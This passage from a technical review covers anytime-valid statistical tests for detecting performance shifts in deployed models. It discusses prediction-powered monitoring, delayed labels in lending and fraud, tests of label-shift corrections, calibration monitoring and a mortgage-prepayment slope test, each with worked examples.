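Csillag and colleagues tested their method on a random forest that predicts the type of forest cover. The null hypothesis was that its error rate never exceeds the validation error plus a tolerance (they suggest five percentage points). They used labels for about 0.5 percent of the cases. A second model predicted the random forest's errors and learned from each new label.

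One stream had no shift. In the other, they switched true labels at random, with a probability that rose from 0 at the start to 1 halfway through. They compared four tests:

| Test | No shift | Switched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | No alarm | Late alarm |
| Prediction-powered | No alarm | Much earlier alarm |
| Prediction-powered with chosen labels | No alarm | Slightly earlier still, with slightly more labels |
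| Naive imputation | No alarm | Alarm before the error rate passed the limit |

Naive imputation raised a false alarm, and its wealth was extremely high when it did, so a larger threshold would not have solved the problem. This weakness did not appear on the stream without a shift.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the predictions made detection faster. Switching labels at random leaves the inputs unchanged, so no model can predict from them which labels were switched, and predictions of these errors add nothing to the best bets on the labels. Some of the speed may instead come from the small bets. In the stream without a shift, the prediction-powered wealth stayed near 1, while the wealth from labels alone was lower and would have had more to recover after a change. Csillag and colleagues also report no false-alarm rates or average delays over repeated runs.

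Their second test looked for any change in the error rate. It uses a scheme by Shekhar and Ramdas that starts a new confidence sequence at every case and reports a change when no single error rate fits all the sequences. The scheme guarantees only an average run length.

Here the probability of a switched label jumped from 0 to about 21 percent three tenths of the way through the stream, then rose slowly to 36 percent. The prediction-powered version located the change accurately. The version that used only the true labels, again for 0.5 percent of cases, found no change.

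### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues add predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's labelled test of the running risk. At each step, the monitor receives n labelled and N unlabelled cases and estimates the current risk by

(mean true loss on the labelled cases) + η·(mean predicted loss on the unlabelled cases − mean predicted loss on the labelled cases).

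Both means in the second bracket have the same expected value, because both sets of cases come from the same distribution. The bracket therefore has expected value zero, and the estimate is unbiased for any weight η fixed before the batch is observed. With η = 1 this is the estimator from the start of this section, and with η = 0 it does not use the predictions.

The variance is smallest at

η = Cov(true loss, predicted loss)/((1 + n/N)·Var(predicted loss)).

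When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the best weight for the clinic is 0.76 on the source distribution and 0.23 when rulers mislead the error estimator. With that lower weight, the clinic needs 89 percent as many labels as it would without predictions, instead of 217 percent. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from the 60 most recent steps. They found that shorter windows work better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

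The weight also affects the range of the estimates. Suppose the only labelled case in a batch is one that f got right, but the estimator predicted an error there and nowhere else. The estimate is then 0 + η(0 − 1) = −η. At the other extreme it can reach 1 + η. The confidence sequence requires values between 0 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues choose a maximum weight η_max and rescale each estimate R̂ to

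(R̂ + η_max)/(1 + 2·η_max).

With η_max = 1, this divides a rise in the error rate by three, so the predictions must reduce the variance enough to make up for it. The range depends on the maximum weight, so some of this shrinkage remains even when the clinic uses a weight close to zero.

The rest of the method works as in the labelled test, with the same alarm rule. To compute the upper bound on the source risk, the monitor pairs each labelled source case with its own block of unlabelled ones and applies a betting method to the corrected losses.

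The theorem limits the probability of a false alarm to δ_S + δ_T, the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities, which is the same limit as for the labelled test. It holds for any sequence of distributions and any predictor, as long as the loss is bounded, the cases are independent and every step has at least one randomly chosen label. It does not require Assumption 4.1 or its weaker successor, which the label-free monitors need.

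Some clinics get labels only occasionally, for example at every tenth step. For the steps without labels, Zhang and colleagues use Schirmer and colleagues' label-free bound. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this version still raised the alarm earlier than the labelled test, but its guarantee again depends on the assumption behind the label-free bound.

### Experiments on images, language models and radio signals

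In the image and language-model experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. The total false-alarm probability was usually 25 percent, which is high for a monitor whose alarms lead to retraining. At 5 percent, all the detection delays would be longer.

For the image test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs and monitored a 32-layer neural network. A much deeper network supplied the predicted labels. They then repeated the test using the monitored network's own predictions as labels. Because those predictions always match themselves, they needed a different loss and used the squared difference between the label and the network's confidence, which is larger when the network is less confident.

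For the language-model test, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B on questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. Other language models acted as judges and supplied the predicted labels.

| Experiment | Risk passes the limit | Prediction-powered alarm | Labelled test's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, deeper network as predictor | Step 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
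| Noisy images, model's own labels | – | About 760 | About 790 |
| Language model with a judge | Step 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

One true label per step made more difference than the predictions did. Adding predictions to the labelled test, which used only that label, shortened the delay by 20 percent in the first image experiment and by 12 percent for the language model. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor could use the unlabelled images but raised no alarm in the first image experiment.

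The alarm comes earlier with a better judge. With the adaptive weight, the average alarm came at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The GPT-4.1 alarm came 170 steps after the risk passed the limit, compared with about 250 for the labelled test. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the weight at 1, the alarms came at steps 461 and 528, so the weakest judge brought almost no benefit. In another experiment with inaccurate predictors, the adaptive version did about as well as the labelled test, while the fixed weight could do worse.

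They also simulated the language-model test without a harmful shift. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15 percent at every step.

In the telecommunications test, a base station with 16 antennas decodes signals from a phone, and its estimate of the radio channel becomes outdated as the signal's direction changes. Known pilot symbols provide true labels without the need to pay a specialist. Each block of data had one pilot for monitoring and 32 symbols whose true values the station didn't know. The decoder's own outputs served as the predicted labels, and the prediction-powered monitor again raised the alarm earlier on average than the labelled test.

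### Comparing the two methods

Using predictions has a different drawback in each method. The prediction-powered e-value has to make small bets, while prediction-powered risk monitoring has to allow for a wider range of estimates. The table compares the resulting detection delays at the clinic, in steps of 16 cases, with one label for every 16 cases and a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. The error rate rises above a known limit of 20 percent at the first case. I calculated the delays from the growth rates above and Zhang and colleagues' approximation, using the best settings for the bets and the bounds. The error estimator again misses a fifth of errors.

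| Method | Error rate rises to 25% | Error rate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on labels alone | 406 | 29 |
| Prediction-powered e-value | 184 | 22 |
| Labelled test of the running risk | 528 | 55 |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring, η = 1 | 413 | 68 |

Predictions reduce the variance of the risk estimate by more than half in both columns. But for the larger rise, the wider range outweighs this gain, and the monitor would detect it sooner without predictions. A smaller maximum weight would remove most of this disadvantage.

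The e-value looks better here, but the calculation assumes that the clinic knows the best bet, which favours the e-value. Its null hypothesis is also stricter, like that of Timans and colleagues' test, because a single case with an expected error rate above the limit violates it. A clinic that wants to ignore short lapses should therefore prefer the running risk. Both monitors can be slow to react if f has worked well for a long time, but restarting the e-value as described earlier can avoid this.

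For the e-value, a random draw decides whether each arriving case gets a label, while Zhang and colleagues' monitor suits a specialist who labels a fixed number of random cases each week. The e-value also allows more kinds of tests, including ones that don't involve a mean, because the correction works for any product of bounded factors.

GLIDE, an open-source Python library, implements prediction-powered risk monitoring with a limit that the user fixes in advance, so it needs no bound for the source risk. Its documentation page *Monitors* suggests averaging only over recent batches to shorten the detection delay after a long stable history. But the page's guarantee covers the average over the full history, so a moving window would need a new guarantee.

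*Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron) constructs confidence sequences that can use prior knowledge about the predictor. If the clinic expects little bias, it can choose a prior centred on zero, which makes the intervals narrower when the measured bias is small and wider when it is large. In experiments on flight, forest and galaxy data, predictions narrowed the intervals, and the prior narrowed them further for moderate numbers of labels. On genetic data, where the predictions were worse, the prior made the intervals wider than those from labels alone.

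A wrong prior doesn't invalidate these intervals, but their guarantee is only asymptotic. Kilian and colleagues started counting errors after 40 labels in most of their experiments. They also assume that all cases come from one distribution, which is what a monitor is supposed to check. The method is more useful for measuring f's error rate on a fixed archive. A specialist can label random photographs from the archive one at a time and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

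## Using true labels that arrive late

Some labels arrive for nearly every case, but only after months. An e-process can use them if the monitor fixes each bet before the label arrives and updates its wealth when it does. Late labels delay the alarm, and they can cause a false one if the time a label takes to arrive depends on its value.

### When a delay is harmless

Suppose the clinic tests whether f's error rate is at most 10 percent. It sets Z = 1 for a wrong answer, and each label multiplies its wealth by 1 + b(Z − 0.1). The false-alarm bound then requires that, if the null hypothesis is true,

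E[Z | everything known just before the label arrives, and that it arrives now] ≤ 0.1.

If cases are independent and the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the arrival time gives no information about Z, and the condition holds. The clinic can then use labels in whatever order they arrive. It can also set its bet on a case long after seeing the input, using labels that have arrived in the meantime.

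The clinic could instead use the labels in the order the patients came. If each bet depends only on the inputs so far and the labels of earlier patients, the wealth after n cases is the same as it would have been without delay, so the bound holds even if the delay depends on the outcome. But the clinic must then wait for a late label before it can use any later ones.

### Defaults that arrive before repayments

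A lender makes 100 one-year loans at the start of each month, and 10 percent of borrowers default, with the defaults spread evenly over the year. The lender learns of each default when it happens but can be sure of a repayment only at the end of the year. It tests the true hypothesis that the default rate is at most 10 percent. With b = 1, a default multiplies the test's wealth by 1.9 and a repayment multiplies it by 0.9.

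During the first year, every label that arrives is a default, so each factor is 1.9, when the factors should have a mean of at most 1. The wealth passes 20 at the fifth default, which the lender can expect after about three months. By the time the first repayments are certain, about 65 borrowers have defaulted and the wealth is around 10¹⁸.

After the first year, a typical month brings 10 defaults and 90 repayments, and the bias seems to be gone as long as lending stays steady. Repayments come from year-old loans and most defaults come from newer ones, so a change in lending affects defaults sooner. If the lender doubles its lending, then six months later a typical month brings 15 defaults and still 90 repayments. Defaults now make up 14 percent of the arriving labels, although no borrower has become riskier.

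Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, warns of the same bias in fraud detection, where customers report some frauds within days but other transactions take months to resolve. One can extrapolate from these early labels only by assuming that the reporting pattern stays the same.

A safer remedy is to wait for whole cohorts. The lender ignores every outcome until all 100 loans from a month have reached their term, and then uses them all. Each loan now counts whatever its outcome, so the bound holds again. If the default rate doubles to 20 percent, the best bet needs about 68 loans to reach a wealth of 20, which is less than a month's lending. But the lender has to wait a year for their outcomes, and meanwhile it makes about 1,200 loans under the new conditions.

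The lender can shorten the wait by choosing a label known for every loan at the same early age, such as default within three months. The normal rate is then 2.5 percent. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 300 loans, and the last of these turns three months old about five months after the change. However, this tests a different claim, so the monitor would also raise an alarm if the same borrowers defaulted sooner, and it would miss a rise in late defaults.

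Waiting doesn't help when some labels never arrive. Suppose the clinic eventually learns the diagnosis of 90 percent of patients with cancer, who need treatment, but of only 30 percent of the others. At the normal prevalence of 12.5 percent, cancer makes up 30 percent of the diagnoses it learns. A prediction-powered correction can't remove this bias unless the clinic knows how the probability of getting a label depends on the diagnosis.

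A monitor that tests only for a rise in prevalence can stay valid by counting every missing diagnosis as harmless. With a fixed positive bet, this can only lower the wealth, so the false-alarm bound holds no matter how the labels went missing. It also reduces the monitor's power. If the clinic learned of only half its cancers, the prevalence would have to more than double before evidence built up.

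### Proxies to watch in the meantime

Until the labels arrive, an operator can watch proxies such as the distribution of the model's scores. Solozobov tested three proxies, which measured changes in the scores, the input features and the model's uncertainty. The data were 590,540 online transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a classifier on the first 30 days, introduced artificial changes into five later 30-day windows, and used the classifier to score the transactions in those windows.

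| Change | Windows in which the combined proxies detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise in three input features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the features and altered labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels only | 0 of 5 |

The last row had to be zero, as it would for any monitor that uses only the inputs. In the final window, the classifier's F1 score was 0.008 instead of 0.142, but the proxies showed no difference.

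The perfect detection in the first row overstates how useful the proxies are. In the first window, they reacted to noise that did not lower the F1 score, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. They also used fixed thresholds, which give no bound on false alarms over time.

Solozobov lists four other kinds of proxy: disagreement between models, operational signs such as complaints and manual reviews, early outcomes, and approximate labels from other sources. Solozobov did not test these but judges each moderately able to detect concept shift. Complaints and early outcomes contain some information about the true labels, so they might work where the tested proxies failed. They also bring back the problem of timing, since defrauded customers complain while satisfied ones say nothing. For shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, Solozobov recommends checking true labels regularly,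 at intervals shorter than the longest gap the organisation can tolerate.

### Confirming a correction

Unlabelled data can also help adjust the model's predictions. When the clinic's flag rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, black-box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, estimates the new prevalence at 25 percent. The clinic can prepare corrected predictions immediately and use the late labels to test whether the corrections are an improvement. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* provides a test for this, and *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends it to other kinds of correction.

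Let p(y | x) be the original predicted probability of label y, and let w(y) be the proposed new frequency of that label divided by its old one. The corrected probability is

p_w(y | x) = w(y)·p(y | x)/λ(x), where λ(x) = Σ_y w(y)·p(y | x).

When the label Y of a case with input X arrives, the clinic multiplies its wealth by

p_w(Y | X)/p(Y | X) = w(Y)/λ(X).

If prevalence rises from 12.5 to 25 percent, the weights are 0.25/0.125 = 2 for cancer and 0.75/0.875 ≈ 0.857 for harmless lesions. For a lesion with an original cancer probability of 30 percent, λ = 2 × 0.3 + 0.857 × 0.7 = 1.2, and the corrected probability is 0.6/1.2 = 50 percent. The wealth is multiplied by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 if the lesion turns out to be cancerous and by 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 if it is harmless.

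The null hypothesis is that the original predictions are right, so that each label has probability p(y | x) given its input and all earlier cases. The mean of the factor is then

Σ_y p(y | x)·p_w(y | x)/p(y | x) = Σ_y p_w(y | x) = 1,

and the wealth is a test martingale. In the example, 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1. The calculation holds for each input separately, so the inputs can follow any distribution. Delays do no harm if they carry no information about the labels.

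The clinic has to fix the weights before it sees the labels used to test them. If it estimates the weights from data, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* requires those data to be separate from the tested stream. This separation is essential for labelled data, but the clinic could probably relax it for unlabelled data and use the photographs of the patients whose labels it is waiting for. If patients are independent and the null hypothesis is true, one patient's photograph gives no information about another's diagnosis.

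An earlier section showed that label shift, covariate shift and a new camera can all produce the same flag rate. Late labels can help tell them apart. The table assumes that the clinic's predicted probabilities depend only on the flag. The correction raises them from 56 to 75 percent for flagged lesions and from 1.6 to 3.6 percent for passed ones.

| Why the flag rate rose to 30% | Cancer among flagged lesions | Cancer among passed lesions | Typical path of the wealth |
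|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: prevalence is now 25% | 75% | 3.6% | Reaches 20 after about 100 labels |
| Covariate shift: original predictions still right | 56% | 1.6% | Falls to 1/20 after about 100 labels |
| New camera: more false positives | 38% | 1.8% | Falls to 1/20 after about 40 labels |

Choi uses a second alarm, which rejects the correction when the wealth falls to 1/20. If the corrected predictions are exactly right, the reciprocal of the wealth is a test martingale, so the probability of ever rejecting them is at most 5 percent. With the new camera, this alarm would stop the clinic from raising its cancer probabilities when it should lower them.

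### What a confirmation means

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* reports simulations with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a mean and a variance for a numerical outcome. When the outcomes followed the original predictions, 3.25 percent of 2,000 streams raised a false alarm within 200 observations at α = 0.05.

The test is very sensitive to poor calibration. The false-alarm rate was 36.45 percent when the true variance was twice the predicted variance, and 90.65 percent when it was four times the predicted variance. Nothing had shifted in these streams, but the null hypothesis was false because the model was overconfident from the start. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a clinic would need to check its predicted probabilities on labelled source cases before using this test.

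Another simulation compared a correction fixed in advance with one estimated from a small batch of labels. With ten labels, the average log loss on new data was 1.794 for the original predictions, 1.652 for the estimated correction and 1.586 for the fixed one. But the fixed correction used the true shift, which nobody would know in practice. The estimated correction achieved about two thirds of the same improvement, so a fixed correction based on a rough guess at the shift could easily do worse than the estimated one.

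When the wealth reaches 20, the clinic can reject the original predictions, but this doesn't prove the corrected ones are true. The log wealth is the total difference in log score between the two sets of predictions, so the corrected predictions only have to score better than the original ones. In Choi's second paper, the true mean of a normally distributed outcome rose by an amount that varied with the input. A correction of half the true size led to rejection in all 5,000 runs of 200 observations. It took a median of 23 observations, compared with 16 for the exact correction. A correction of twice the true size led to rejection in 82 percent of runs, although its growth rate was zero.

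The correction can also win when it models the wrong kind of change. Choi tested a correction that raised the predictions' variance by 80 percent, using data in which only the mean had changed. It won in 62 percent of runs after a moderate change in the mean and in 97 percent after a larger one. An engineer who took such a win as proof that a sensor had become noisier would look for the wrong fault.

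The clinic can also update its correction after each label, as it does with other bets. In the same simulations, updated corrections detected the change in every run, after a median of 25 observations. However, an alarm from an updated correction is evidence only against the original predictions, not for any particular replacement.

### Monitoring calibration

A clinic with no correction in mind can use late labels to test whether the model's calibration has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which does this for models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome. When the outcome arrives, the monitor computes U, the probability the model had given to an outcome at or below the observed one. If the model gave a patient an 80 percent chance of leaving hospital within six days and the patient stays exactly six days, U is 0.8. For a perfectly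 calibrated model, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the values of U are independent and all follow one distribution, which need not be uniform, so a model that has always been overconfident causes no alarm. The monitor ranks each value among the earlier ones, as a conformal test martingale does, and bets according to a histogram of past p-values. It divides its capital among all possible start times, as described earlier, giving a share of 1/(s(s + 1)) to a start at case s, so its false-alarm probability is at most α.

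Farran tested it on a neural network using 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. The table compares its mean detection delay with that of ADWIN, a popular detector that compares averages over a window of adjustable length.

| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, everywhere | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, everywhere | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

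PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of streams and detected the change in all the others. But for the local change, it typically needed most of the 2,500 changed cases, because the change at first affected only part of the input space and the unaffected cases weakened the evidence. At the clinic, a fault that affects only one type of lesion could go unnoticed for just as long.

ADWIN detected every change faster than PITMonitor and raised false alarms in only 0.9 percent of streams. Its guarantee doesn't cover an endless stream, but on these data an operator would have been better off with ADWIN. The comparison probably doesn't show PITMonitor at its best, because all three changes made the network's errors larger. PITMonitor should have an advantage when a model becomes overconfident while its average error stays the same, but Farran did not test such a case.

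PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves. After a long stable period it reacts slowly, because its histogram changes slowly. It is also vulnerable to informative delays. If a hospital records each stay when the patient leaves, the first outcomes to arrive are all short stays with low values of U, and the longer stays that follow would look like a shift.

### Which loans, and how many

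For yes-or-no outcomes, a monitor can separate a change in the number of events from a change in which cases they happen to. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for models that predict mortgage prepayment, in which a borrower pays off a loan early, usually to refinance it. When interest rates fall, prepayments rise across all kinds of loans, and the model's predictions are too low even if it still ranks the loans correctly.

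Let θ be the model's predicted log-odds for a loan. Xu assumes that the true log-odds in month t are α_t + β_t·θ. The level α_t shifts the true log-odds of every loan by the same amount. The slope β_t measures how strongly outcomes depend on θ, and it is 1 if differences in θ between loans match the differences in their true log-odds.

Suppose that the model gives loan A three times the odds of loan B, and that exactly one of them prepays. The probability that it is A is

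3^β/(3^β + 1),

which is 75 percent for β = 1 and 63 percent for β = 0.5. A refinancing wave multiplies the odds of both loans by the same number, which cancels. The same holds for a whole month of loans. Given the number of prepayments, the probability that a particular set of loans prepaid depends on the slope but not on the level.

Xu uses this probability to bet each month that the slope has fallen below a fixed limit. If the slope never falls below the limit, the wealth is a test supermartingale, so its probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, however much the level changes. The guarantee requires the logistic model to be correct and the loans to be independent given the month's level.

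The data covered 1.3 million loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company. Xu estimated a slope of 0.759 on the years 2001 to 2003 and, after allowing for uncertainty and a tolerance of 0.10, set the limit at 0.646. The final test ran from January 2016 to August 2025 on two models, one retrained every January and one frozen in 2015. A separate monitor of the level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but the slope test raised none. The estimated slopes over the whole period were well above the limit, at 0.91 for the retrained model (whose estimate also included earlier years) and 0.76 for the frozen one. The evidence therefore favoured adjusting the level of the predictions over rebuilding the models.

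Xu also tested for changes in the slope in either direction, restarting confidence sequences as in the second forest-cover test in the previous section. This test reported a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. It guarantees only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, which is weak for a test that ran for 116 months. But false alarms were rare in simulations with the same loans and a constant slope of 0.759, occurring in about 2 percent of runs for the frozen model and 4 percent for the retrained one. Even so, the reported rise is doubtful, because the retrained model's average slope was slightly lower after the alarm than before it.

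The results also cast doubt on banks' common practice of tracking a model's AUROC from month to month. When Xu simulated outcomes with a constant slope, the simulations reproduced 70 percent of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUROC from 2016 on (95 percent interval, 48 to 100 percent). Most of the changes in monthly AUROC may therefore be unrelated to whether the scores have become less informative.

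Ignoring the level slows detection. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A restarting version of the slope test detected this in 99 percent of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM on the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81 percent of runs where only the level had changed.

Prepayments are known within the month, so Xu's monitor doesn't have to wait for its labels. The lender with one-year loans does have to wait, but it might be able to use the same cancellation. If defaults are rare and a fixed share of them happen in the first three months, counting only these early defaults multiplies every loan's odds by roughly the same number. The lender could then test the slope after three months without knowing that share. Xu did not test this approach, and it would fail if the riskiest borrowers also default soonest.
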